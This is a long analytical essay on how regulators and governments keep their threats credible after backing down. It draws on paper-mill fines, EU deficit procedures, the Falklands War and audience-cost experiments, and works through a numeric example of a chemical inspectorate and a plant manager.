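For every month from 1990 to 1996, the two economists recorded whether each discharge pipe had exceeded its limit for each pollutant, which gave them 32,953 observations. They then estimated how the chance of a violation at a mill depended on whether the regulator had fined any mill in the jurisdiction during the previous twelve months, and on whether it had fined that mill itself. The first variable affects the fined mill and its neighbours alike, so it captures the regulator's reputation. The second captures any extra effect on the fined mill, such as fear of a heavier penalty next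 time.

A fine reduced the chance of a violation across the whole jurisdiction by about 64% over the following year through the regulator's reputation alone. The total reduction at the fined mill was 67%, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In a state with ten mills, where about 2% are in violation in a typical month, a 64% reduction would mean roughly one violation a year instead of two or three. Formal warnings and orders without fines had no detectable effect.

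Regulators tend to fine the mills that violate most, and those mills go on violating more than others for reasons unrelated to the fine. In a simpler version of the analysis, the fined mill therefore seemed to improve less than its neighbours. The difference disappeared once Shimshack and Ward allowed for each mill's average record over the period. A study of retreats would face the same problem in reverse, because regulators probably back down most often where violations are hardest to stop.

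Unusual spells of violation that would have ended anyway probably explain little of the improvement after a fine, since they lasted about three months and regulators took more than five, on average, to impose a fine. A political change that led to both the fines and the improvement is harder to rule out. If a state elected a governor who had promised to punish polluters, the mills might have cleaned up in response to the election, and the analysis would have attributed the improvement to the first fine.

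The mills also reported their own violations, so they could have responded to a fine by lying. To check for this, Shimshack and Ward compared months with and without an inspector's visit. They found no sign that mills behaved or reported differently, even in the year after a fine.

The study supports an assumption behind all the earlier calculations, that managers watch what a regulator does to others and adjust. It does not measure the effect of a retreat, which cannot be estimated by simply reversing the sign of the 64% figure. Suppose that a resolute regulator fines 12% of violations and a reluctant one 2%, and that the mills think the two equally likely. A fine raises the probability that the regulator is resolute from 50% to 86%. An unpunished violation lowers it only to 47%, because both types leave most violations unpunished.

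An overseer that rarely acts or threatens to act loses little credibility each time it does nothing. The chemical inspectorate lost far more on 1 March because it had named a plant, a penalty and a date, and a resolute inspectorate would nearly always have carried out the threat.

The benefit of a single fine may not last either. The estimated reduction shrank to 27% in the second year and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A regulator that fines one mill and then takes no further action may lose most of the benefit, even if it never backs down from a threat.

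### The European Union's deficit limit

The European Union has threatened governments over their budgets for more than twenty years. Under its rules, a member state's deficit should not exceed 3% of GDP. If it does, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a series of steps that ends in a fine for countries that use the euro. The member states' finance ministers make the formal decisions, so they oversee one another, and a minister who votes to punish a colleague this year may need that colleague's vote next year. As of early December 2026, no country had paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

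The most famous retreat came in November 2003, when EU finance ministers suspended proceedings against France and Germany for exceeding the deficit limit. The Commission had asked the ministers to move both countries a step closer to sanctions, but its proposal did not get enough votes. The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice, which annulled the suspension in 2004 but did not make them adopt the Commission's proposals. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules.

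Deficits shrank at first, though one would expect them to have grown if this had destroyed the threat. The French and German deficits were both below 3% of GDP in 2006, and the combined deficit of the euro countries was under 1% in 2007. Then the financial crisis pushed most of these countries far over the limit. The economy explains this pattern better than the threat's credibility does. Slow growth had enlarged the French and German deficits and made ministers reluctant to punish the two countries, and a recovery then reduced the deficits without a fine.

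Greece's economy grew quickly for much of the mid-2000s while its deficit stayed well above the limit. This looks like better evidence of harm, but the retreat cannot have started the breaches, because corrected figures later showed that Greece had been breaking the limit before 2003 too. The retreat could still have done damage that the figures don't show. Governments might have saved more in the good years before the crisis if they had feared the ministers, but nobody can observe the budgets they would have passed.

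After the euro crisis, governments made fines harder to block. From 2011, a fine recommended by the Commission would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it. The first real test came in July 2016, when the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits. Each faced a fine of up to 0.2% of GDP, which for Spain would have been about €2 billion. The new rule had made it harder for the ministers to back down, but the Commission could still do so. It recommended a fine of zero, citing the countries' economic difficulties and reforms, and the ministers accepted.

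Again the countries complied afterwards. Portugal's deficit fell to about 2% of GDP that same year, and Spain's fell below 3% in 2018. An assessor who expected either government to respond to the cancelled fines with open defiance would have been wrong. However, both economies were recovering, so these results do not show that leniency works.

Under the current rules, in force since 2024, the Commission mainly watches how fast a government's spending grows. In June 2026 it found that nine countries with open deficit procedures, including Hungary, were taking effective action, according to the European Commission's *2026 Spring Semester Package presents a roadmap for advancing economic resilience* (2026). By November the Commission no longer considered Hungary's action effective and was also dissatisfied with Bulgaria, whose procedure had begun only in July. It took no further steps against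 the other eight countries, which include France and Italy, but left their procedures open, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*.

Bulgaria uses the euro, so it could become the first country to pay such a fine. The ministers had told it in July to limit spending growth to 4.2% in 2026, and the Commission now expects 10.7%. BNT's *European Commission Recommended that Bulgaria Be Fined for Non-Compliance* gives the proposed fine as 0.02% of GDP, a tenth of what Spain and Portugal faced. According to Fakti.bg's *EC requests a sanction of up to €25 million for Bulgaria*, the ministers must still agree that Bulgaria has failed to act, and the Commission then has 20 days to recommend the fine. The ministers meet on 11 December.

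Bulgaria may have overspent because the EU had never fined anyone, but its finance ministry blames long political instability, according to Fakti.bg's *EC recommends a fine for Bulgaria over excessive deficit*. Parliament had no stable majority until May and passed the 2026 budget only on 24 July. Those dates are easy to check, which makes the ministry's explanation more credible than most excuses. But parliament passed that budget two weeks after the ministers had set the spending limit, so the government had at least some chance to respond.

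The small size of the fine may be a better explanation than either of these. The overspending amounts to 2.3% of GDP, more than a hundred times the proposed penalty of about €25 million. Even a government certain it would be fined might well have spent the money, in which case Bulgaria's behaviour is not evidence of whether it believed the threat. The Commission has also warned that it could restrict EU payments to Bulgaria, which might hurt more than the fine.

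Fining one government could still influence others, as small fines on some paper mills influenced other mills. But a mill could assume that its regulator would treat it much like a neighboring mill. France and Italy have less reason to assume they would be treated like Bulgaria, because they are far larger and carry more weight among the ministers. Daniels raises the same doubt about the federal government's threat to withhold highway money from states that would not raise their drinking age. The holdouts were Wyoming, South Dakota and Louisiana, and he wonders whether the federal government would have been as firm with California, Florida and New York.

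## Choosing between acting, warning again and letting the violation pass

An overseer makes a threat hoping never to have to choose between intervening and backing down. The reluctant inspectorate wrote to the chemical plant because it wanted compliance, which has a payoff of 0. Once the plant commits a violation, the inspectorate can only close it, with a payoff of −6, or do nothing, with a payoff of −4. In the example, these payoffs are the same on 1 March as on the day of the letter. In practice, both options often get worse as the deadline approaches.

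### Why the choice is worse than it looked

Quemoy is a small island just off the Chinese coast that the Nationalists kept when they lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949. The United States later promised to defend Formosa, the Nationalists' main territory, but left its intentions about Quemoy unclear. Schelling suspected that Washington had no real wish to take risks for the island and might have preferred it to fall in 1949. By 1958 China was contesting it openly, and the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, held that the United States must not give it up under duress. The island had not become more valuable, but abandoning it under attack would have given China a reason to doubt the American promise to defend Formosa.

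The inspectorate has the same difficulty once the whole town has read its letter. Before that, it could have ignored the solvent and lost 4, but now the managers of other plants are waiting to see what it does. An overseer can easily exaggerate this problem, though. In the statistics on military disputes, yielding over one kind of issue did much less harm to credibility on other issues, so an overseer should count only the threats that an observer would group with the one being tested.

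The watched party can also make intervention more expensive by not preparing to comply. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) gives the example of US fuel economy standards, which Congress set in 1975 for cars from the 1978 model year onwards. In 1984 and 1985 manufacturers asked for relief for the coming model years, and the government granted it, but only as those years began. By then the manufacturers had no time to redesign their cars. If the government had refused, they would have had to meet the standard by changing the mix of cars they sold, which is more expensive than redesigning them.

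A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. Kleit's formulas show how this can happen. Suppose each unit of improvement is worth 1 to society, and improving by any amount, early or at the last minute, costs the square of that amount. The best plan is to improve by half a unit early and half a unit late. Each half costs 0.25, so society gains 0.5. If the firm does nothing early, meeting the one-unit standard at the last minute costs 1, which cancels the benefit. Halving the standard would still leave a gain of 0.25. A government that cares about public welfare will therefore halve it, and a firm that foresees this will do nothing early.

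Yet American carmakers did fit pollution controls in the 1970s, after loud complaints and some delay. In Kleit's model, a firm may prepare to comply because it doesn't know whether the agency or the president will decide. The agency always enforces the rule, while the president would weigh the costs but may or may not be able to overrule the agency. If he grants relief, the firm learns that he can, and it doesn't prepare the next time.

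The firm then does best either to do all the early work or to fall so far short that any president who can grant relief will do so. Narrowly missing the standard would waste the firm's effort, because the president would rather enforce the standard than show the firm that he can be swayed. In Kleit's most favourable numerical case, the firm prepares only if it sees less than about a 55% chance that the president decides. If the government cares little about the future, as it might just before an election, the limit drops to 20%. Kleit concludes that a government may have to be less "reasonable" to make such rules work.

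An overseer should therefore look at how far the watched party fell short of what was required. A small shortfall suggests that it tried to comply, while a large one may mean that it couldn't, or that it wanted to make enforcement too harmful to carry out. If the plant's manager had installed most of a treatment unit over the winter, a closure on 1 March might have lasted a week. Because he installed nothing, the closure will last all summer, and the town will blame the inspectorate for the lost wages.

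### Acting after two retreats

Suppose the inspectorate has already backed down twice and the plant violates again. The manager puts the threat's credibility at 21% and will comply only if it is above 25%. The inspectorate is reluctant to close the plant but is now considering it.

The manager expects a resolute inspectorate to act after 90% of violations and a reluctant one after 20%, so a resolute inspectorate is 4.5 times as likely to order a closure after a violation. Under the same updating rule as before, one closure raises credibility to 24.6%, just below the level needed for the manager to comply. A second raises it to 37%, and the manager complies.

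Closing the plant leaves the inspectorate 2 worse off than tolerating the violation. If it values each period at 80% of the one before, the second closure adds a loss of 1.6, for a total of 3.6. Each later period of compliance then avoids a violation worth −4 to the inspectorate. The first such period is worth 2.56 today and the next 2.05. Closing the plant twice is therefore better than tolerating the violations if at least two more periods follow.

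| Periods left, including this one | Tolerate every violation | Close the plant, twice if there is time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.0 | −6.0 |
| 2 | −7.2 | −10.8 |
| 3 | −9.8 | −10.8 |
| 4 | −11.8 | −10.8 |
| 5 | −13.4 | −10.8 |

After the first closure, the inspectorate sees no change in the manager's behaviour. At 24.6%, a violation is still worth 0.03 to him on average, so he violates again. If the inspectorate concludes from this that closures don't work and stops, it has lost 2 for nothing. It should not begin unless it is prepared to act a second time.

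The inspectorate would have done better to act sooner. After its first retreat, the credibility of its threat was 28%, and a closure at the next violation would have raised that to 45%. The inspectorate would have lost 2 instead of 3.6 and ended up with a stronger threat.

The calculation is sensitive to how much the inspectorate loses by acting. If the manager's failure to prepare makes each closure worth −8 instead of −6, the extra loss from acting twice doubles to 7.2, and the inspectorate needs four further periods to recover it. An inspectorate that values each period at less than about 58% of the one before is too impatient to ever recover the loss from two closures, however long it supervises the plant. Compliance also may not last, because at 37% credibility, an order that raised the manager's gain above 3.5 would tempt him to commit another violation.

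A more basic weakness is that the manager may see that the inspectorate acted to look tough, which overseers often want to do after backing down. *Revisiting Reputation* cites Clare and Danilovic's study of long-running rivalries, which found that countries that had backed down in one crisis were more likely to start the next dispute. It also gives the example of President Gerald Ford, who wanted to show resolve after Vietnam and so responded forcefully when Cambodia seized the American container ship *Mayaguez* in 1975.

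Suppose the manager learns after the closures that a minister had told every inspectorate to make an example of somebody this year, so that 60% of reluctant ones would have acted. A resolute inspectorate is then only 1.5 times as likely as a reluctant one to have ordered each closure. The manager complies while the campaign lasts, since even a reluctant inspectorate will probably close his plant. Once it ends, the two closures leave credibility at 22% instead of 37%, and he goes back to violating. An overseer that acts for show can get obedience this way, but only while the watched party expects it to keep acting.

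### What another letter can add

The inspectorate could instead send a third letter. If it only repeats the threat, the manager again learns nothing from it.

Suppose the inspectorate sends the letter anyway and then tolerates the third violation. Credibility falls only from 21% to 20%, because it was already close to its floor of 20%, but the further retreat makes recovery take longer. Two closures are enough to restore compliance after two retreats, but after three they raise credibility only to 23%, and the inspectorate needs a third closure.

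A further warning is worth sending if the watched party may have missed the earlier ones. In the autumn of 1950, as American forces advanced through North Korea towards the Yalu River, China tried to warn that it would fight rather than let them occupy the whole country. Schelling, relying on Allen Whiting's history, could not say whether the Americans failed to receive the message, failed to understand it or did not believe it. He thought they would at least have left their troops less exposed if they had understood it. China then sent its army in secretly and attacked by surprise. Schelling suggests that an early and conspicuous entry might have persuaded the American-led command to stop advancing. An overseer that intends to act but doubts its warnings have been heard may do better to let the other side see it prepare.

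The plant manager has read both letters, so he doesn't need to hear the threat again, but he might need new information. Suppose the inspectorate sends him a court's advance permission to seal the gates, and that 60% of resolute inspectorates would have obtained one by now but only 10% of reluctant ones. Sending it would raise the inspectorate's credibility from 21% to 26%, slightly more than a closure would, and just enough to make him comply.

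The inspectorate might also be able to give a warning in Schelling's sense. For example, laboratory tests might have found solvent in the town's drinking water. If tolerating the next violation would be worth −9 to the inspectorate, even a reluctant inspectorate would prefer to close the plant, which is worth −6. It could then share the test results and explain why they make closure its better option, without making a new commitment. The two earlier retreats would be weaker evidence that it will back down again, because a violation did it less harm then.

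Without such news, a new deadline mainly gives the inspectorate another chance to back down. It should not set a date until it has decided what it will do when that date arrives.

### When the watched party disbelieves an overseer that will act

At 21% credibility, the manager expects to gain 0.3 by violating. Suppose a new director has taken over who would rather close the plant than let a violation pass. The manager violates as usual and gets −6, while the inspectorate gets −3. If he had known this about the director, he would have complied and both would have got 0. This is the worst combined outcome possible with a resolute overseer, and it happens even though the manager reasoned correctly from the record.

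An overseer can cause this mistake without any change of director, by tolerating small violations until it meets one it cannot accept. Schelling imagined the United States letting the Soviet Union take California, then attacking in full force when it tried to take Texas. He joked that the Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", because the Americans had in effect told them they could have Texas.

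The Falklands War of 1982 began with a mistake of this sort. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Falkland Islands Review* (1983), the official British inquiry led by Lord Franks, contains much of the evidence. In December 1976 a helicopter from HMS *Endurance*, a Royal Navy ship that patrolled the area, found an Argentine military presence on Southern Thule, an uninhabited island that Britain claimed. Britain asked for an explanation and then protested formally, but did not publicize the matter, which became known in Britain only in May 1978.

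British intelligence discovered that Argentina had expected a stronger reaction and would have removed a British scientific party from South Georgia in reprisal if Britain had captured its men. The government's intelligence committee judged that Argentina had wanted, among other things, to test the British response, and that a weak one could encourage further military action. In 1978 Britain proposed an agreement on scientific work that would have legitimised the Argentine base, and the Argentines were still there four years later.

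Britain had not threatened to use force over Southern Thule, so this was inaction rather than a retreat. But in November 1977, as relations worsened, ministers sent a nuclear-powered submarine to the Falklands and two frigates to wait about a thousand miles away. They kept the force secret, and the committee found no evidence that Argentina ever knew of it, so the deployment probably did not deter Argentina.

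Argentina did see the next decision, in June 1981, when the British government confirmed that it would withdraw *Endurance* to save money. Lord Carrington, the foreign secretary, had warned the defence secretary that Argentina would take any reduction as a sign of weaker commitment to the islands. Argentine newspapers reported that Britain was "abandoning the protection of the Falkland Islands", and an intelligence report in September quoted an Argentine diplomatic view that the withdrawal was a deliberate political gesture. Carrington raised the matter again in January and February 1982, without success. *Endurance* was still in the South Atlantic when Argentina invaded on 2 April, so its presence did not prevent the invasion, and any harm from the decision to withdraw it came from what Argentina inferred about Britain's intentions.

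The Argentine foreign minister had also concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate. For most of the previous decade, he would have been nearly right. In 1976 the chiefs of staff advised that recapturing the islands was possible but would take a brigade and all the navy's amphibious ships. In 1977 David Owen, then foreign secretary, told his colleagues that Britain could not defend the islands without an unacceptable diversion of resources. They expected some form of leaseback, under which Argentina would hold sovereignty while Britain went on governing.

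Britain had lost little by tolerating a hidden camp on an empty island, but tolerating the invasion, an armed seizure of a British community, would have badly damaged the government and probably brought it down. On 1 April President Ronald Reagan had telephoned the Argentine president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, to tell him that Britain would fight, but the invasion fleet was already at sea. About 900 people died in the war.

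A watched party can conclude that tolerated violations are good evidence only about violations of the same size. The lesson for overseers is harder to apply because they may not know in advance what they would fight for. Schelling wrote that a commitment of this kind is more a prediction than a policy, and that nobody could have said confidently in May 1950 whether the United States would defend South Korea. But Carrington's letters show that a government can at least ask how an opponent will interpret a cut before announcing it.

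### The case against acting to save face

The calculation for the inspectorate left out the possibility that closing one plant might leave it unable to close another. Treisman's *Rational Appeasement* (2004) includes this possibility in a chain-store model, in which a central power faces two challengers in turn. Even a weak power may fight the first challenger to impress the second if its resources are unlimited, as Kreps and Wilson found. But if they are limited, fighting the first can deplete them so much that the second attacks as a result.

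Suppose an inspectorate that has never backed down has money for one contested closure this year. Plant A's deadline falls in March and plant B's in June. If the inspectorate closes plant A, the manager of plant B knows the money is gone and violates. A reluctant inspectorate then ends the year with −10 (−6 for the closure and −4 for the violation it can't stop), and a resolute one with −7. If the inspectorate lets plant A's violation pass, it can still threaten plant B. B's manager learns nothing from the retreat, because he knows a resolute inspectorate would have done the same. Credibility stays at 55%, B complies, and either type ends the year with −4.

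Treisman's central argument is that yielding is no evidence of weakness where even a resolute overseer would yield. He finds that, if the stakes are fixed, an overseer with limited resources can sensibly fight for its reputation only when they are in a middle range. When the stakes are high or low, fighting the first challenger defeats its own purpose. The same is true if the overseer sets its own demands and fighting would use up a lot of its resources.

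Treisman notes that Machiavelli, whom opponents of appeasement like to quote, made an exception for a ruler with several enemies, who would be wiser to give some possessions to one of them. Treisman's own historical evidence contrasts the British Empire, whose break-up seems to have been slowed by selective concessions, with Spain under Philip IV, which hastened its decline by fighting for its reputation regardless of the losses. The comparison illustrates his argument but is a poor test of it, because the two empires differed in so many other ways.

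The argument depends on observers knowing about the limit. If the manager of plant B has never heard of the inspectorate's budget, he treats the retreat at A as ordinary evidence, and credibility falls to 28%. He still complies when violating would bring him his usual gain, but not when he has a more profitable order to fill. Treisman also assumes that the central power knows how much each challenger would lose by fighting, and recommends asking less of those who would lose least. If an inspectorate doesn't know this and goes easy on the plants that seem readiest to sue, every plant will soon seem ready to sue. Treisman also accepts that giving way is never rational against an opponent who means to destroy the state in a single round.

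Treisman's overseer yields to save its strength for another fight. In his 2022 doctoral thesis, *Dovish Reputation Theory*, Schwartz argues that fighting can also damage the reputation it was meant to protect. An exhausting war may leave the public and its leaders unwilling to fight another, and foreign governments can see signs of this. Schwartz tested the argument with survey experiments on the public and on members of the British Parliament, statistics on party manifestos and military disputes, and case studies of the First World War and the first Iraq War. He found that backing down harms a state's reputation for resolve, other things being equal. But visible war-weariness harms it too, and this harm can equal or outweigh what the state gained by standing firm.

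According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026), Schwartz expects a backlash to be more likely when a war aims to change a regime rather than restrain its aggression abroad, involves few direct security interests, has high costs, or ends in defeat. Somalia met at least two of these conditions. In October 1993, after eighteen American soldiers had died there, President Bill Clinton sent more troops and argued that giving in would make it "open season on Americans". The troops still left within six months.

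The inspectorate faces the same danger. After two closures, the manager thinks there is a 24% chance that it is resolute. But he has also seen it lose a lawsuit and the support of friends in the town, and he wonders whether it would go through that again. If he thinks there is a one-half chance that a resolute inspectorate has turned reluctant, credibility is 28% instead of 37%, and he still complies. He goes back to violating only if he puts that chance above about 70%. A backlash therefore has to be severe to cancel the benefit of acting. It may have been severe enough at Southern Methodist University, where punishing the school seems to have put the college sports body off ever using that punishment again.

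The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in early 2026 may turn out to be another case. President Trump had said he would back Iranian protesters, but for some time he did nothing. Nadia Schadlow, his former deputy national security adviser, told the *New York Times* that she thought this inaction was in the back of his mind when he attacked, and that afterwards nobody would doubt that the United States would act when it said it would. Schwartz's theory implies the opposite, because polls in March already showed fairly strong opposition among Americans. Schadlow was guessing at Trump's motives, but if she was right, Iran faced the danger described above, of judging an overseer by a recent failure to act when that failure had made the overseer more willing to act.

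### Withdrawing the threat openly

An overseer that has decided not to act can either keep the threat in place and hope that nobody tests it, or announce that the threat no longer applies. If the inspectorate announces this, the plant will keep discharging solvent and the inspectorate will lose 4 each period, as it would if it bluffed and the plant called the bluff. But it avoids adding another retreat to its record, so it would still need only two closures, not three, if it later decided to enforce the limit. Plants that have not yet caught it bluffing will also keep taking its letters seriously on other matters.

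Schelling doubted that an overseer could get out of a commitment so easily. He pointed out that commitments would be worthless in the first place if a declaration could undo them, and that escaping one makes others less credible too. Dulles, for example, could not simply have announced in 1958 that Quemoy wasn't worth fighting over.

An inspectorate that drops its threat before a violation is changing its policy, but if it waits until afterwards, it is backing down and explaining itself after the fact. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the Western powers did not use force to stop it, and then had to argue that nobody had violated their essential rights. Some people on their own side were disappointed. Schelling thought that if the American government had foreseen something like the wall and planned not to oppose it, it could have prepared people for it and avoided some of the embarrassment.

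An overseer can back down late more easily if its threat was vague. In September 1962 the Soviet government declared that an attack on Cuba would be the beginning of war. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba and demanded the removal of Soviet missiles. The Soviet statement the next day accused the United States of piracy, treated the matter as an American quarrel with Cuba, and did not directly address the demand about the missiles. Since a blockade was not quite the attack described in September, the Soviet Union could play down its commitment without openly breaking its word. The inspectorate cannot do this, because its threat named a plant, a limit and a date.

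It needs a reason instead, one as good and as easy to check as the late ship. Kleit's model suggests also asking whether the watched party could have created the reason on purpose. A nationwide shortage of treatment units is acceptable by this test, but the hardship of closing a plant that has made no preparations is not, because accepting that excuse shows every other manager that they can get the same relief by failing to prepare.

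On these terms, withdrawing the threat is better than acting or bluffing when too few periods remain to recover the cost of two closures, or when the inspectorate needs its money and lawyers for a more important violation. It is the wrong choice if the plant's managers would take it as permission to do something much worse, as Argentina may have done after Southern Thule. The inspectorate can reduce this danger by saying where it would still act. For example, it might write that it will no longer close plants for exceeding the solvent limit, but will close any plant that discharges more than three times the limit. The managers will judge this new threat by the inspectorate's past record.

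## Making the next threat costly to abandon

After two retreats, the inspectorate could send a third letter, but its payoffs would still be −6 for closing the plant and −4 for letting the violation pass. The manager puts the chance of closure at 21%, and he complies only when it is above 25%. The inspectorate can raise his estimate above 25% without closing the plant if it changes what it would lose by acting or by backing down, or if it does something that a reluctant inspectorate would not do.

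### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways of doing this. Leaders "tie their hands" when they arrange to suffer later if they don't follow through. They "sink costs" when they pay for something in advance, such as mobilising troops.

Suppose the inspectorate's director publicly promises to resign if the plant is still open and over the limit after the deadline. If losing the director would lower the inspectorate's payoff by 3, backing down is now worth −7, while closing the plant is still worth −6. Even a reluctant inspectorate would then close the plant, and any penalty above 2 has the same effect. If the manager believes the penalty is real, he complies, the director stays, and the inspectorate loses nothing.

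A smaller penalty might also be enough. If it made reluctant inspectorates act after 25% of violations instead of 20%, the threat's credibility would rise to 26%, and the manager would comply when he stood to gain the usual amount from a violation.

Suppose the inspectorate instead spends 1 on newspaper advertisements announcing the deadline. When the deadline arrives, closing the plant is worth −7 in total and backing down −5, so backing down is still better by 2. The advertisements can work only by persuading the manager that the inspectorate is resolute, and he has no reason to think so if a reluctant inspectorate would have bought them too.

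In this example, no amount of advertising passes that test. A reluctant inspectorate gets 0 instead of −4 if the manager believes it, so it would spend up to 4 on advertising. A resolute inspectorate closes the plant and gets −3 if the manager doesn't believe it, so it would spend only up to 3. Any advertising cost that deters the reluctant inspectorate therefore also deters the resolute one.

Sinking costs works better when resolute overseers differ from others in how much they mind the violation. If a resolute inspectorate valued tolerating the violation at −9 and closing the plant at −6, it would pay up to 6 to be believed, and spending 5 would prove its resolve. Sinking costs also works when the upfront step is easier for a resolute overseer to take. Getting advance permission from a court to seal the gates is an example, if resolute inspectorates have usually done the legal work already.

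Laboratory results on sunk costs are mixed. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) describes a 2016 experiment by the political scientist Kai Quek. Players with high resolve were more likely to pay sunk costs, but the payments didn't change what observers believed. In later experiments, reported in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found that both sunk costs and tied hands could raise credibility when the costs were high.

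### Public pledges and audience costs

The director's promise to resign helps only if somebody would hold the director to it. An audience cost is the penalty that an overseer's public or superiors impose for making a threat and then backing down. Fearon argued in 1994 that such penalties make democratic leaders' threats more credible, because voters can remove a leader who bluffs.

The manager has to be able to see that the audience heard the threat, that the threat was too specific to reinterpret later, and that the audience would punish a retreat. The last is the hardest to see. Past cases are a poor guide because leaders avoid backing down when they expect harsh punishment, so the largest penalties may never appear in the record.

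The political scientist Michael Tomz avoided this problem by using survey experiments. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) describes one in which 1,127 American adults read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. Half read that the US president stayed out, and half that the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of how the president had handled the situation, compared with 33% of the others. The gap of 16 percentage points is the audience cost. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) reports that this cost grows as the leader escalates further before backing down.

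Politicians seem to expect voters to punish empty threats. In 2006 Tomz and three students gave nearly the same story to 47 members of the British House of Commons and asked how most British voters would react. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59% predicted disapproval, compared with 15% of those who read that the prime minister stayed out. Because there were so few participants, the true gap could be anywhere from about 19 to 66 percentage points.

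These experiments show that the penalty is above zero, but the inspectorate needs to know whether it is above 2. Trager and Vavreck make this objection in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*. They argue that Tomz did not compare the cost of backing down with the cost of going to war, so his result does not show whether a leader would rather fight. A president might accept a 16-point loss of approval to avoid a long war.

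Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that the public's penalty for backing down matters much outside surveys. They found hardly any sign of it in crises since 1945. The clearest evidence would be a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for threatening it and not following through, and they found no clear case of this. They class the Suez crisis of 1956, which involved the plainest ultimatum they examined, as one in which a democracy backed down and its public did not punish the leader.

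A public that seems to punish a leader for bluffing has often wanted a hard line from the start. In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile. The British public was already furious, and members of the cabinet were pressing the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to stand firm. Salisbury published his stern letters to the French, which some historians have read as a way of making it harder for himself to back down. But he might have been punished just as much for conceding if he had never published them.

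The same problem affects the director's pledge. If the minister wants the plant closed, she will be angry that it stayed open, with or without a pledge, and the manager should already have counted her anger in his estimate. The pledge adds only the extra punishment for breaking it.

Leaders can also use excuses to get out of a threat. Snyder and Borghard list some, such as saying that the opponent did something slightly different from what the threat covered, or that a token gesture had already carried out the threat. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, a survey experiment from the 2016 presidential transition, supports them. It found that Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for backing down, but that he and Barack Obama could both reduce the penalty by saying that the retreat was in America's interest. A director can always say that backing down was in the town's interest.

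A large penalty for backing down does nothing if the watched party doesn't notice it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence that audience costs played a part. One was the Cuban missile crisis, a favourite example among believers in audience costs, in which Kennedy announced the blockade on television. According to Takei and colleagues' summary of Trachtenberg's evidence, Khrushchev did not give American domestic politics serious weight.

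Takei and colleagues then tested the point from the target's side. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign country in dispute with the United States over a military base. When its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then didn't, participants' estimates of the leader's approval at home were 28.6 points lower than when the leader made no threat. People can evidently work out that a foreign public will dislike a bluff. But the survey asked them to think about that public, which nobody asked Khrushchev to do. A plant manager who reads the local paper and knows the minister's reputation is probably better placed than Khrushchev or the participants to judge how the public would react if the minister backed down.

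The experimental effect also appears outside the United States. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) repeated four well-known experiments, including one on audience costs, in seven democracies including Brazil, India, Japan and Nigeria, and found that the results generalised well. However, they tested only whether each effect ran in the expected direction, so its size is still in doubt.

An overseer can face a penalty for backing down even if it has no voters. In the survey by Takei and colleagues, the perceived penalty was about the same for a dictator as for an elected government. Of the British members of parliament whom Tomz's team interviewed, 46% thought a democratic leader was more likely than a dictator to lose power after backing down, but 32% thought the dictator was more likely to. Some explained that a dictator has nobody to share the blame with. If they are right, a pledge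 from a named director is more credible than one from a committee, whose members can blame each other.

A threat may have a little effect even without an audience to hold the overseer to it. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) let defenders in a laboratory version of the chain-store game send threats that cost nothing. The threats deterred opponents in the early rounds, and defenders who had made them became more eager to fight. An overseer that has backed down twice should not expect the same response, because the manager has already seen it fail to carry out its threats.

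### What an unpunished retreat reveals

When an overseer backs down, observers also learn how its audience reacts. If the director faces no consequences after the first retreat, the manager has reason to expect none after the next. This is an inference from the theory, since the survey experiments asked people to judge a single retreat, but a simple calculation shows how much it could matter.

Suppose the manager thinks the minister is equally likely to be strict or lenient. A strict minister would punish 80% of retreats and a lenient one 10%. The inspectorate will prefer closing the plant only if the punishment multiplied by its probability exceeds 2.

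| Retreats that went unpunished | Chance that the minister punishes the next one | Punishment needed to make closure the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 4.4 |
| 1 | 23% | 8.8 |
| 2 | 13% | 15 |

Before the first retreat, the prospect of a reprimand worth 5 would have been enough to make the director carry out the threat. After two retreats, the penalty would have to be three times as severe. Public pledges are therefore least useful to an overseer after it has backed down, when it most wants to make one.

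If the minister had dismissed the director after the second retreat, the manager would now put the chance of punishment at 55%, and a penalty under 4 would bind the successor. A superior who wants an agency's future threats to work therefore has a reason to punish a retreat even when it was sensible at the time.

The manager should apply this reasoning only to retreats that the minister knew about and had no good reason to forgive. If she accepted the late ship as an excuse, he has learned little about how she would treat a retreat without an excuse. If she now stands beside the director at a press conference and promises to enforce the new resignation pledge, her own reputation is also at stake, so her silence over the old letters is weaker evidence of what she will do.

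### Rules, delegates and courts

A law can make closure the default. For example, the plant's permit could lapse on the deadline unless an official certifies that the discharge is within the limit. An inspectorate that wanted to back down would then have to sign a false certificate. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats creating commitments and sending costly signals as separate ways institutions can influence states. Such a law may do both, because the inspectorate has to fight for it in parliament before being bound by it.

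The manager needs to know who takes the samples and who signs, as well as what the law says. A rule that removes discretion at one step can leave it at the step before, and the overseer will back down there instead, as the European Commission did when it recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal. A legislature can also amend the rule, though that takes time and attracts attention.

The inspectorate could instead hand the decision to somebody who would want to close the plant after a violation. Suppose a river authority run by anglers takes over closures, and its members value a closure at −1 and a violation at −4. The authority would act after 90% of violations, as a resolute inspectorate would, and it has never backed down.

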